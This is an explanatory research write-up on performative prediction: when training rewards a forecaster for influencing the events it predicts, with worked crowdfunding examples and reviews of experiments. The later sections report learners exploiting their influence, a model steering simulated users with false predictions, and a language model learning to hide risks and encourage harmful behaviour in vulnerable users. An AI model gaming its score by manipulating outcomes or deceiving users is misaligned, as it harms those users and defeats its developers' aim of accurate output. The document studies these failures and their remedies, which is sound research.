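A training update takes the forecast's influence into account if it compares forecasts using the outcome that would follow each one. Q-learning does this because it averages the scores of each forecast separately, and a policy gradient does it when each sampled forecast goes to a different campaign. Backpropagation through a simulator does it for forecasts that differ by an infinitesimal amount, since the slope of f gives the difference in their outcomes. Gradient descent on a label does not, because it compares neighboring forecasts against the single outcome that occurred. On a historical question, there is no influence to account for, because the outcome is the same for every possible forecast.

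| Training method | Outcome used to judge each alternative forecast | Terms in the update | Crowdfunding forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the sampled score | the one that occurred | accuracy | 60% |
| Policy gradient, one campaign per forecast | its own | both | 80% |
| Q-learning on realized scores | its own | both | 80% |
| Backpropagation through a simulator that outputs f(p) | its own, simulated | both | 80% |
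| Group-relative policy gradient, one campaign for all forecasts | the one that occurred | accuracy | 60% |
| Any method on a historical question | the one that occurred | accuracy | the event's fixed probability |

### When several forecasts share one outcome

The group-relative row matters for language models because they are often trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. When the prompt is a forecasting question about the real world, all the sampled forecasts are scored against the same outcome, because the event happens only once.

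Suppose GRPO samples two forecasts for one campaign, 60% and 80%, and the website publishes their average, 70%. The campaign then succeeds with probability 0.64. The expected loss is 0.232 for the 60% forecast and 0.256 for the 80% forecast, so training favors 60%. If the website had instead published each forecast for a separate campaign, the expected losses would have been 0.240 and 0.232, and training would have favored 80%.

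*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the sampled forecasts do not affect their common outcome, subtracting the group's average reward only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of samples. The following derivation is new; it starts from that result but allows the forecasts to affect the outcome.

Let the forecasts be p₁, …, p_G with average m. The website publishes m, and the campaign succeeds with probability f(m). Each forecast earns the reward −(pᵢ − y)². Its advantage Aᵢ is its reward minus the group's average reward. Since y² is common to all the rewards, it cancels:

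Aᵢ = 2y(pᵢ − m) − (pᵢ² − the group's average of p²).

Averaging over the outcome replaces y with f(m). When the forecasts are close together, this gives

E[Aᵢ] ≈ −2(m − f(m)) (pᵢ − m).

The factor 2(m − f(m)) is the accuracy term at m, and f′ does not appear. If each forecast instead has its own outcome, with success probability f(pᵢ), the same approximation gives

E[Aᵢ] ≈ −[2(m − f(m)) + (1 − 2m) f′(m)] (pᵢ − m),

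which contains both terms. The influence term disappears in the shared case because a forecast that makes the campaign more predictable improves the rewards of the whole group. Subtracting the group's average removes the common improvement.

The cancellation is generally only approximate, because each forecast is part of the published average and so slightly affects the outcome. The remaining effect vanishes as the forecasts cluster more tightly. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution and f is a straight line, the cancellation is exact, and the expected update is 1 − 1/G times the accuracy term, the same factor that Ye and colleagues found without influence.

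This result depends on the baseline. Some policy gradient methods use a learned estimate of the reward instead (*Uncalibrated Reasoning*, 2025). A learned baseline isn't calculated from the current group's rewards, so it can't remove the improvement they share. With normally distributed forecasts and a straight-line f, the update then keeps the whole accuracy term and 1/G of the influence term. With four samples in the crowdfunding example, training would settle at 62% instead of 60%.

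Another variant, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* describes this as an unbiased estimate of the advantage. That is correct when one response cannot affect the rewards of the others, but this condition fails when the responses share an outcome that the forecasts influence. RLOO's advantages are proportional to those in the derivation above, so the influence term cancels here too.

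Running each sample in its own simulated world restores the influence term, because the group then contains forecasts with different outcomes. A developer can therefore change what training optimizes by moving a forecaster from real questions to a simulator, even if the score and the algorithm stay the same.

### Are language models trained on live questions?

Most published attempts to train language models as forecasters use historical questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, and added 100,000 generated questions in a second experiment. The reward was the negative Brier loss. The model received news headlines from before a chosen past date. The questions had been collected together with their outcomes, so the model's forecasts could not affect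 those outcomes. The researchers still describe the training as online because the model saw each question once, in chronological order.

Later work has kept this design. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used 7,076 training questions about news events and sampled eight responses to each. A separate system determined the outcomes from later news without seeing the forecasts. Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events and let the model search an archive of news as it stood on several dates before each event resolved. This resembles live forecasting, but the outcomes were already fixed when the model made its forecasts.

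Models trained on historical questions can still give exaggerated forecasts. The original version of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues derive a formula for how this changes the training target when groups are large. For forecasts clustered closely around an accurate 60%, the formula gives an effective target of 69%. Near 60%, rewards within a group vary more after a failure than after a success, so the division shrinks the updates after failures more. As the forecast rises, the target rises too, so training pushes the forecast toward 100%.

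The 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues fit this explanation. With standard GRPO and no additional safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when they left out the division. A self-fulfilling influence would also reward exaggerated forecasts, but these forecasts had no influence on the outcomes. Overconfidence is therefore weak evidence that training has optimized a forecaster's effect on events.

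*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest live case of within-episode resolution. At 20:00 each day, the system gives a model about 500 new questions that should resolve the next day. The model searches the web and assigns a probability to each. At 20:30 the next day, the system retrieves the available outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model with GRPO.

This training probably did not reward influence. Han and colleagues describe storing the forecasts until the outcomes arrive and do not mention publishing them. One of their example questions is about the highest temperature in Dallas, which no forecast could change. Even if people had read the forecasts and reacted, the influence term would have approximately canceled, because the system sampled four responses to each question and scored them all against the same outcome. One question in their separate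 benchmark, which they did not use for training, is about which words Google will say during its next earnings call, and someone who read the forecast could change that outcome.

Some work on time-series forecasting explicitly assumes that the choice of forecast does not affect the outcome. *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026) states this assumption. It stores several alternative forecasts and later scores them all against the observed values. If the assumption were false, the alternative closest to what happened would still score best, but the scores would not account for what each alternative would have caused.

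Some forecasting systems reward a model for following a rubric, a list of criteria for good research and reasoning, instead of using outcomes. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) presents this as a way around delayed and noisy outcomes. A rubric score given before the event doesn't reward the model for changing the event, though it also doesn't directly reward accuracy.

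An ordinary commercial product could meet the conditions that these experiments lack. Suppose a company shows each customer one forecast, such as the probability that the customer will finish a course, and later trains on the results with a policy gradient. Each forecast has its own reader and outcome. If the customers react to the forecasts, the updates contain the influence term, even though no customer sees more than one forecast.

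Language models already train under these conditions when they forecast their own success. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model answers a question and states its confidence that the answer is correct. Each response has its own outcome, because one answer may be right and another wrong. Here developers want the model to influence the outcome, but only by answering correctly.

A proper score alone would not reward correct answers. A model could earn a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Suppose the reward is instead one point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss. An answer that is correct with probability c, stated with confidence c, then earns c − c(1 − c) = c² on average, so answers that are more likely to be correct earn more. If the log loss replaces the Brier loss, an answer that is correct 20% of the time, stated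 with 20% confidence, earns −0.30 on average, while a certainly wrong answer stated with zero confidence earns 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* warns that the log loss does not reward correctness in this setup, while a bounded score such as the Brier loss can.

### Estimating the influence on purpose

A developer who wants the lowest performative risk can estimate the missing term and add it to ordinary gradient descent. Izzo and colleagues' version, performative gradient descent, assumes that the developer knows the general form of the data's distribution, such as normal, but not how its parameters respond to the model.

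The algorithm begins with a few updates that use only the accuracy term. In each later round, the developer deploys the current model, collects data and estimates the distribution's parameters. The algorithm divides recent changes in these parameters by the corresponding changes in the model to estimate how the distribution responds to the model. It uses this estimate to calculate the influence term, then updates the model using both terms.

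In the crowdfunding example, the outcomes of the first two forecasts, which were 20% and 44%, are enough to calculate the slope of 0.4. At a forecast of 44%, the accuracy term is −0.192 and the influence term is 0.048. The influence term is positive because, below 50%, a lower success rate would make the outcome more predictable. The total is still negative, so the forecast rises. Once the forecast passes 50%, the influence term becomes negative and pushes the forecast past 60%, up to 80%.

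Izzo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a loss of θz, where z has mean a₁θ + a₀ and a₁ is positive. Gradient descent without the influence term can converge only to −a₀/a₁, but the optimum is −a₀/(2a₁), half as far from zero.

To separate the effects of the model's parameters, the method needs at least as many past deployments as there are parameters. One deployment is enough for a single forecast, but a language model has billions of parameters, which makes the method impractical in this form. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) keeps the division into two terms and estimates the unknown response during training. It still assumes that the developer knows the family of distributions.

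Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a more direct method for cases where the prediction affects the outcome but not the other data. The developer first fits a model that predicts the outcome from the facts of the case and the prediction people saw. For each new case, a search then finds the prediction with the lowest expected loss. The fitting step is ordinary supervised learning with only an accuracy term, so the method takes the influence into account during the search.

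### Why training only approximates the optimum

An update that contains both terms moves the forecast in the direction that lowers the performative risk, but training may stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest. In the bank-run example, the performative risk under the Brier loss has one local minimum at a forecast of about 3%, with an expected loss of 0.078, and another at 100%, with a loss of 0.054. Between them, the risk peaks at about 52%. Training that starts at 30% and takes small steps therefore ends at about 3%, even though the loss is lower at 100%.

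The starting forecast and the update rule can together determine how likely the bank is to have a run. From an initial forecast of 55%, gradient descent with the outcome as a label moves the forecast to 10%, where the chance of a run is also 10%. From the same start, a method that follows both terms moves the forecast to 100%, where the chance of a run is about 95%.

Proofs of convergence therefore need assumptions that exclude such landscapes. Izzo and colleagues assume that the performative risk is convex (it curves upward everywhere) and prove convergence to a point where its gradient is close to zero. Errors in the estimated distribution limit how close the gradient gets to zero. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) proves that its algorithm reaches the optimum when regularization outweighs the environment's response to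 the policy. A developer training a forecaster for the public has no particular reason to expect either condition to hold.

Noise also limits what training can find. Telling the scores of the 60% and 80% forecasts apart takes about 5,500 outcomes per forecast. FutureWorld issues 500 questions a day, so collecting that many would take 11 days per forecast, even if every question had the same response function. Policy-gradient updates can move the model in the right direction before the difference is statistically clear, but random variation can outweigh such a small advantage for a long time.

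A policy gradient can reinforce only the forecasts that the model samples. If a model always answers 60%, it never receives a score for 80%, and a group of identical forecasts produces no update. Gradient descent on a label doesn't need to sample other forecasts, because one outcome is enough to calculate how each of them would have scored against it.

Combining the two kinds of information can reduce the exploration needed, and Kehrenberg and colleagues review this approach. Suppose the website has published only the 60% forecast and knows that the slope of f is at most 0.4 in either direction. On the same outcomes, a forecast of 30% would have had an expected loss of 0.33. Publishing 30% could also have changed the outcomes, but this could have lowered the loss by at most 0.048, to 0.282, which is still worse than the 0.240 at 60%. The same reasoning rules out every forecast below about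 55%. It doesn't rule out 80%, so the website has to publish higher forecasts to learn whether they score better.

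## What if the influence takes longer to act than one training episode?

In the example so far, the backers have finished responding to a forecast before their campaign ended, but real audiences are often slower. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of a change in route recommendations, whereas a lender may wait years for applicants to finish adapting to a new credit model. If a training episode ends before the public has finished responding, the score reflects only part of the forecast's influence.

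### A world with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, introduced a model of slow responses called stateful performative prediction. The state is the current distribution of the data. A transition map, Tr, takes the old distribution and the deployed model θ and gives the next distribution:

new distribution = Tr(old distribution; θ).

The original framework of Perdomo and colleagues is the special case in which the old distribution makes no difference.

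In one of the examples that Brown and colleagues give, the new distribution is a weighted average of the old one and the full response to the model. To apply this to crowdfunding, let q be the success rate of campaigns of a certain kind, and let each step last a week. Each week the rate keeps a share d of its old value and takes the rest from the response function:

new q = d × old q + (1 − d) f(p), with f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p as before.

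One reading, which Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, suggest, is that a fraction 1 − d of the population becomes aware of the current model at each step. If the website publishes the same forecast for n weeks, starting from a success rate of q₀, the rate becomes

dⁿ q₀ + (1 − dⁿ) f(p).

With d = 0.5, switching from a long-standing forecast of 60% to one of 80% raises the success rate from 60% to 64% in the first week, 66% in the second and 67% in the third. The rate then approaches 68%.

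Because the outcome now also depends on earlier forecasts, Brown and colleagues redefine stability and optimality. A distribution and a model form a stable pair if deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged and no other model has a lower loss on it. The optimal model has the lowest long-run loss, meaning its loss on the distribution that the world settles into if the developer deploys it forever. If the forecast stays at p, the success rate settles at f(p), so the stable forecast is still 60% and the optimal one is still 80%.

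### What retraining and optimizing methods reach

Suppose the website has forecast 20% for a long time, so 44% of campaigns succeed, and it then starts retraining every week on the latest success rate. Its weekly forecasts are 44%, 48.8%, 52.2% and 54.5%, approaching 60%. The remaining gap shrinks by 30% each week, compared with 60% when backers respond at once.

Memory can also prevent convergence. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the response to the old distribution as well as to the model. Without memory, the condition was εβ/γ < 1, so for the squared loss the limit on ε falls from 1 to 1/2. In their example, the next value of a quantity is 1 + ε(old value + prediction). Retraining sets the prediction equal to the old value, so each change in the prediction is 2ε times the previous one. With ε = 0.6, the changes grow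 by 20% every round.

When influence is self-defeating, memory can instead make retraining steadier. With f(p) = 1 − p and no memory, retraining alternated between 20% and 80% forever. If the success rate keeps half of its old value q, and the forecast has been retrained to q, the next rate is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5, so retraining reaches the accurate forecast of 50% in one round.

A developer who tries to measure the influence may also measure the memory. Hardt's method divides each change in the forecast by the previous one, which gives 0.0336/0.048 = 0.7, although the slope of f is 0.4. The method still gives the correct stable forecast, 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. But a slope of 0.7 implies that the best-scoring forecast is 100%, with an expected loss of 0.12. A website that published 100% would eventually have a loss of 0.24, no better than with the accurate forecast.

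Gradient descent with the outcome as a label still converges to the stable forecast if the influence is weak enough. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, prove this for a learner that updates and redeploys its model after every sample. The samples partly reflect older models, which biases each gradient, but the expected squared distance to the stable solution still shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates. Farina and Perdomo extend their no-regret result to outcomes that depend in any way on the history of models. Such outcomes may never settle, so the theorem guarantees only that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the outcomes that occurred.

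A developer can reach the optimum by waiting for the public to respond. Ray and colleagues study parking prices, which many cities announce quarterly. Drivers adjust slowly to new prices, so the algorithms hold each decision fixed for several steps before updating it. The wait can be short because the leftover effect of earlier decisions shrinks geometrically. With d = 0.5, less than 1% of it remains after seven steps. Under their assumptions, the algorithms converge to the optimum almost as fast as comparable methods do when earlier decisions have no lasting effect.

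*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) presents an algorithm that avoids the wait by extrapolating from past deployments, which it uses to estimate how the next state depends on the model and on the old state. In the crowdfunding example with d = 0.5, raising the forecast by 1 point raises the next week's success rate by 0.2 points, and half of any change carries over to the following week. The long-run effect is therefore 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 points, which is the slope of f. A website that used this number in the influence term would reach 80% without observing the public's full response.

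### How episode length changes the forecast

An ordinary policy gradient neither waits nor extrapolates. The following calculation, which is new, shows where it ends up. In each episode the website picks a trial forecast close to its current average forecast, publishes it for H weeks, and scores it on the campaigns that end in the last week. The calculation makes three assumptions:

- Learning is slow, so the success rate settles around f(p) before the average forecast p moves much.
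- Each episode inherits the success rate that the previous episode left behind.
- The update gives a forecast no credit for the success rate that it passes on. This follows if the website draws each trial forecast independently, because the inherited rate then has nothing to do with the current trial.

If an episode begins with a success rate of q₀, it ends with a rate of d^H q₀ + (1 − d^H) f(p). The current forecast cannot change q₀, so the score contains only a fraction k = 1 − d^H of the forecast's influence. Once the success rate has settled at f(p), the average update follows

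2(p − f(p)) + k(1 − 2p) f′(p).

This is the gradient from the previous section with a smaller influence term. In the crowdfunding example it equals zero at

p = (0.72 − 0.4k)/(1.2 − 0.8k).

With d = 0.5, the results are:

| Episode length H | Fraction of influence in the score | Forecast | Success rate after it | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.5 | 65% | 62% | 0.2365 |
| 2 weeks | 0.75 | 70% | 64% | 0.2340 |
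| 3 weeks | 0.875 | 74% | 66% | 0.2327 |
| No limit | 1 | 80% | 68% | 0.2320 |

When the update includes the influence term, the forecast therefore settles somewhere from the stable forecast of 60% (k = 0) to the optimal forecast of 80% (k = 1), depending on how long the episode is.

Training with short episodes settles on a forecast below 80% because exaggerating adds to the loss immediately, while most of the reduction from influencing the outcome comes later. Suppose the website has forecast 60% for a long time, with an expected loss of 0.240, and switches to 80%. Its expected loss is 0.256 in the first week and 0.244 in the second, and falls below the old level only in the third, to 0.238. Switching to 65% instead lowers the loss in the first week, to 0.2395.

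The numbers depend on the setup. If the success rate returned to 60% at the start of every episode, the forecasts for one, two and three weeks would be 63%, 68% and 72%. The table's forecasts are higher because exaggeration in earlier episodes has already raised each episode's starting rate. If the website scored the forecast on every week of the episode instead of only the last, the two-week and three-week forecasts would be 67% and 69%.

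The forecasts also depend on the form of the delay. In another example from Brown and colleagues, equal groups of the population learn about a new model at different times. Suppose a third of the backers respond to a forecast immediately, a third a week later and a third two weeks later. The forecast is then 63% for one week, 68% for two weeks and 80% for three weeks, because everyone has responded by the third week.

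### Who leads and who follows

The speed of the public matters as much as the length of the episode. If the success rate keeps 90% of its old value each week, it takes between six and seven weeks to move halfway to its new level. If it keeps 99%, it takes 69 weeks. The same formula gives these forecasts:

| Share of the old rate kept each week | 1 week | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
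| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 62% | 68% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 60% | 61% | 62% |

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to analyze relative speed when people alter their data to get a better result from a model, as spammers do when they rewrite emails to get past a filter. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to an action first, and the follower responds to it. The paper argues that the slower player leads, because the faster one has time to respond fully before the slower one moves again.

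The performative optimum is the forecaster's best choice as leader, since it takes the public's response into account. The stable forecast corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own action. Kehrenberg and colleagues equate the Nash equilibrium with performative optimality, but the two differ in the crowdfunding example. If the success rate stayed at the 68% that follows a forecast of 80%, the website would do better by forecasting 68%.

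A forecaster that updates slowly has the opportunity to lead, but it also needs an update rule that uses this opportunity. In Zrnic and colleagues' analysis, the slow decision-maker makes random trial changes to its model and uses the resulting losses to decide which way to update it. Brown and colleagues also study a slow learner. It waits for the population to settle before each retraining, but still converges to a stable pair.

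Zrnic and colleagues also state a theorem that conflicts with the calculation above. A slow decision-maker can approach its optimum with epochs of constant length, as long as the population's state carries over between epochs. The one-week episode with d = 0.5 meets the theorem's conditions, so by the theorem the forecast should approach 80% instead of 65%. But the proof includes only the gradual movement of the average model and leaves out the random trial changes. When the score arrives after one week, backers have made only half of their response to the latest trial change, so the update contains only half of the influence term.

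A fast learner retrains before the public has moved far, so it becomes the follower. If people respond mechanically, as the backers do here, the forecast settles at 60%. People who anticipate the retraining can become the leader. Zrnic and colleagues cite reports that ride-hailing drivers sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and returned once fares had surged. *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) likewise treats data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model's training data, as a game in which the learner follows.

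A model can even do better by following than by leading. In a linear regression example from Zrnic and colleagues, people can shift their data by up to 2 units to raise their predicted outcomes. They shift by the full 2 units when the model leads but by only 1 when they lead, because a larger shift would make the retrained model rely less on the data they altered. When people lead, the model's avoidable loss is 0.25 instead of 0.40, in units of the squared strength of the true relationship, and people also receive higher predictions. This advantage depends on people planning around retraining, which voters or depositors reading a forecast may not do.

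### Short horizons and discounting as safeguards

A developer who wants accurate forecasts could keep episodes short, which works well against slow influence. When the success rate keeps 99% of its old value each week, a one-week episode leads to a forecast less than 0.1 points above the accurate one. Short episodes do nothing against influence that acts within them, as the first row of the table shows. One-day episodes would exclude most of a credit model's effect on borrowers but include nearly all of a navigation service's effect on traffic.

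Discounting is a softer form of the same safeguard. The developer credits each forecast with later scores as well as its own, but gives scores further in the future less weight. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a lender that might count future profit in this way, multiplied by a discount rate. Suppose the website publishes a new forecast every week and multiplies the weight of later scores by g for each week of delay. One week's forecast changes that week's success rate by (1 − d) f′(p), and a share d of the change survives each following week. Adding up the discounted effects gives

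k = (1 − d)/(1 − gd).

With d = 0.5, the forecast settles at 80% if g = 1, 75% if g = 0.9, 68% if g = 0.5 and 65% if g = 0. The forecast is exaggerated even at g = 0, when the website gives no weight to later weeks, because half of the backers' response arrives in the week being scored.

A short episode also fails to limit the horizon if another part of training takes later effects into account. Izzo and colleagues' extrapolation method calculates the long-run effect from one-step responses alone. The assumption that forecasts get no credit for the state they pass on also fails if the website keeps the same trial forecast for many episodes. Later episodes in each trial then start from the success rate that the same forecast produced, so comparing trials captures nearly all of the influence, even if every episode lasts only a week. The same happens when a developer runs two models for months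 with separate audiences and keeps the one with the better recent scores. In some experiments, short-sighted learners have also exploited later effects.

Short episodes also limit what a developer can train on. The developer cannot score a forecast of next year's default rate within a one-week episode. The developer has to wait a year for the outcome and can then use it only as fixed data for a later model.

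## Have trained systems been observed to exploit their influence on outcomes?

In experiments, small predictive models have exploited their influence on outcomes, sometimes even when each update used only the current step's score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) contains the first published tests designed to detect this. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a learner's data caused by its own outputs. For example, a news site's recommender that predicts which articles people will click can become more accurate by learning its readers' tastes, or by driving away the readers whose tastes are hard to predict.

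Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden if the learner would not act on it more often than chance, no matter how much capacity and training it had. They suspected that changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive even with the same loss. To check, they built two tests so simple that any learner able to detect the incentive should follow it.

### Two tests for short-sighted learners

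In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers have a mean of zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected loss at that step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the error one step later. This lowers the total expected error over the two steps whenever that variance is greater than 0.25. A learner fails the test if it predicts above 0.5 for the second number to get this reduction.

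In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. Its rewards are:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, and counted only the current step's reward, so the agent should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the agent is improving its own future circumstances.

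Ordinary gradient descent and short-sighted REINFORCE almost always passed. In both tests, an output's influence takes effect only after the step being scored, so neither update gives the output credit for it.

### What an outer loop changes

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts the settings. It copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, so it can select for behavior directly.

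With this outer loop, large populations often failed both tests, although the loss and rewards had not changed. Failures were more common with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection, and in populations of 100 or 1,000 learners than in populations of 10. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by exploiting its influence, and selection then copies it.

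One explanation is that the outer loop has a longer horizon than the learners. It ranks them by their score on the last step of the interval, which depends on what they did one step earlier. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 on that step and one that always defects earns −1/2, so selection favors the cooperator, even though it would have earned more by defecting on that step.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues propose that selection also favors cooperators because an agent's current policy is correlated with its current state. Policies usually persist from one step to the next, so an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now benefiting from it.

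In an example adapted from theirs, all five agents in a population cooperate and earn 0, and then one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step the new defector earns 1/2, but the original one earns −1/2 because it also defected at the previous step. One step later both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0, and selection starts replacing defectors with cooperators. If no other agent switches, all five soon cooperate again.

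Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. They isolated the longer horizon by using REINFORCE as the outer loop and having it maximize the total reward over the interval, which produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. They isolated the correlation by removing the outer loop and using Q-learning with only immediate rewards and occasional random actions.

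In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In a larger set that included those five, 10 of 30 runs failed, and the behavior persisted when the researchers extended the runs to 50,000 steps. The reward table suggests that the agent keeps returning to cooperation because only the first in a series of defections earns 1/2, and each later one earns −1/2. When the agent's average reward for defecting rises above its average for cooperating, it starts to defect repeatedly, which lowers the average for defecting until it cooperates again.

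These failures occurred only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of defecting and earning −1/2, and set its previous action to cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a learner with no outer loop and no concern for later rewards can still exploit later effects, but because the starting point was unusual, it gives little reason to expect this to happen often.

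### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also tested a recommender on a simulated news site with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network predicts which type of article that reader will click, and the site displays an article of that type at the top of the page. Readers of the same type as the visitor then become more interested in such articles, and more or less likely to visit the site depending on how much the article interested them. The recommender can therefore make clicks easier to predict by narrowing its readers' interests or by changing who visits.

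The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 matching trials without it, each with 20 recommenders. The outer loop selected for accuracy every 10 steps. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, the readership and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the readership had usually collapsed to a single type.

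Some drift would occur under any recommender, because the simulation makes readers respond to what they see. A more accurate recommender might also change its readers more without being selected for influence. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused more drift than the others, but at low accuracy they caused less. The researchers infer that only fairly strong predictors can exploit their influence on readers.

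This comparison is less conclusive than the unit tests. It pools recommenders from all stages of training, so two recommenders with the same accuracy may have had different amounts of time to change their readers. The pattern also held only when the initial readership was roughly uniform and its makeup changed faster than individual readers' interests did.

### Rotating learners among environments

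As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round, so it can't benefit from its earlier actions.

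Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with a one-step interval, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped every Q-learning agent from cooperating most of the time.

On the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift caused by population-based training, and it made learning harder for recommenders trained without that outer loop. The copies of the site start with the same readers but diverge, so a recommender adapted to one copy's readers may be poorly suited to the next copy's.

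Even when the copies stay similar, context swapping removes only the benefit of effects that arrive after the learner has moved. If several crowdfunding websites exchanged audiences every week, and half of the backers' response arrived within the week, a policy gradient with one-week episodes would still settle at 65%, as it does without swapping.

### Models trained to steer a decision

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) studies training in which the gradient includes the prediction's influence by design. A model predicts the outcome of each action available to a simulated user. The user then chooses an action based on the predictions, and the model is scored on its prediction for that action. The model can therefore improve its score by steering the user toward an action with a more predictable outcome.

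For example, suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another succeeds 25% of the time, and the user wants success. If the model reports both probabilities accurately, the user picks the first action, and the model's expected log score is −0.69. If the model falsely reports 20% for the first action, the user picks the second, which raises the model's expected score to −0.56 but halves the user's chance of success.

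Hudson's experiments had eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. The simulated user had random preferences and was more likely to choose actions whose predicted results it preferred. Training backpropagated through this choice, so the gradient contained an influence term.

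Without any safeguard, the models became very accurate about the actions that users chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and users' results stopped improving from that point. The problem reinforced itself because a model could do better in training by discouraging users from choosing an action it predicted poorly. Training also worked against correcting that prediction if the correction would make the action more popular.

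Models trained with a zero-sum score, which rewards a prediction only for beating a rival prediction, did not develop this behavior. Their accuracy kept improving on both measures, and the users' results also kept improving.

Hudson also took models that had already learned to steer users and tested three ways of retraining them:

- The fastest method generated two slightly different predictions from the same model and scored them against each other. It also reached the highest accuracy and gave users the best results.
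- Scoring the model against an identical copy of itself was slower. The difference from the fastest method was not statistically significant.
- Removing the gradient through the user's choice worked about as well as using an identical copy, because the two methods produce nearly the same updates. It was significantly less effective than using two different predictions.

Hudson suggests that small differences between the predictions help because the more accurate prediction gains when the user chooses the action on which they differ. This gives the model an incentive to correct predictions about actions it had been steering users away from.

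The experiments show that an influence term can do damage and that further training can reduce that damage. They do not show that such a term would arise by accident, since Hudson added it on purpose. Hudson lists other ways a model might come to seek influence, including selection among competing models and searching for predictions that will score well.

### Language models and simulated users

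Experiments with language models use training methods closer to those of commercial developers, but most reward approval instead of accurate forecasts. They are still relevant because a model's response can change how a simulated user reacts, and training then favors responses that get better reactions.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, on ratings from simulated users. In each iteration, the model held 160 conversations per environment, each with a different starting point. The researchers then trained it to imitate the 10 highest-rated conversations and avoid the 10 lowest-rated.

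One of the four environments that Williams and colleagues tested comes close to having an outcome resolve within the episode. A user asks whether to try something risky, such as gambling, and decides after reading the model's reply. Users who go ahead have a good experience by design and may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and users took the harmful action much more often. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. The reward also depended on the user's ratings, not on whether the model had predicted the action correctly.

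In another environment, users discussed problems such as addiction with a therapy chatbot. Some approved of replies that encouraged harmful behavior. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage the harmful behavior, while giving other users appropriate advice.

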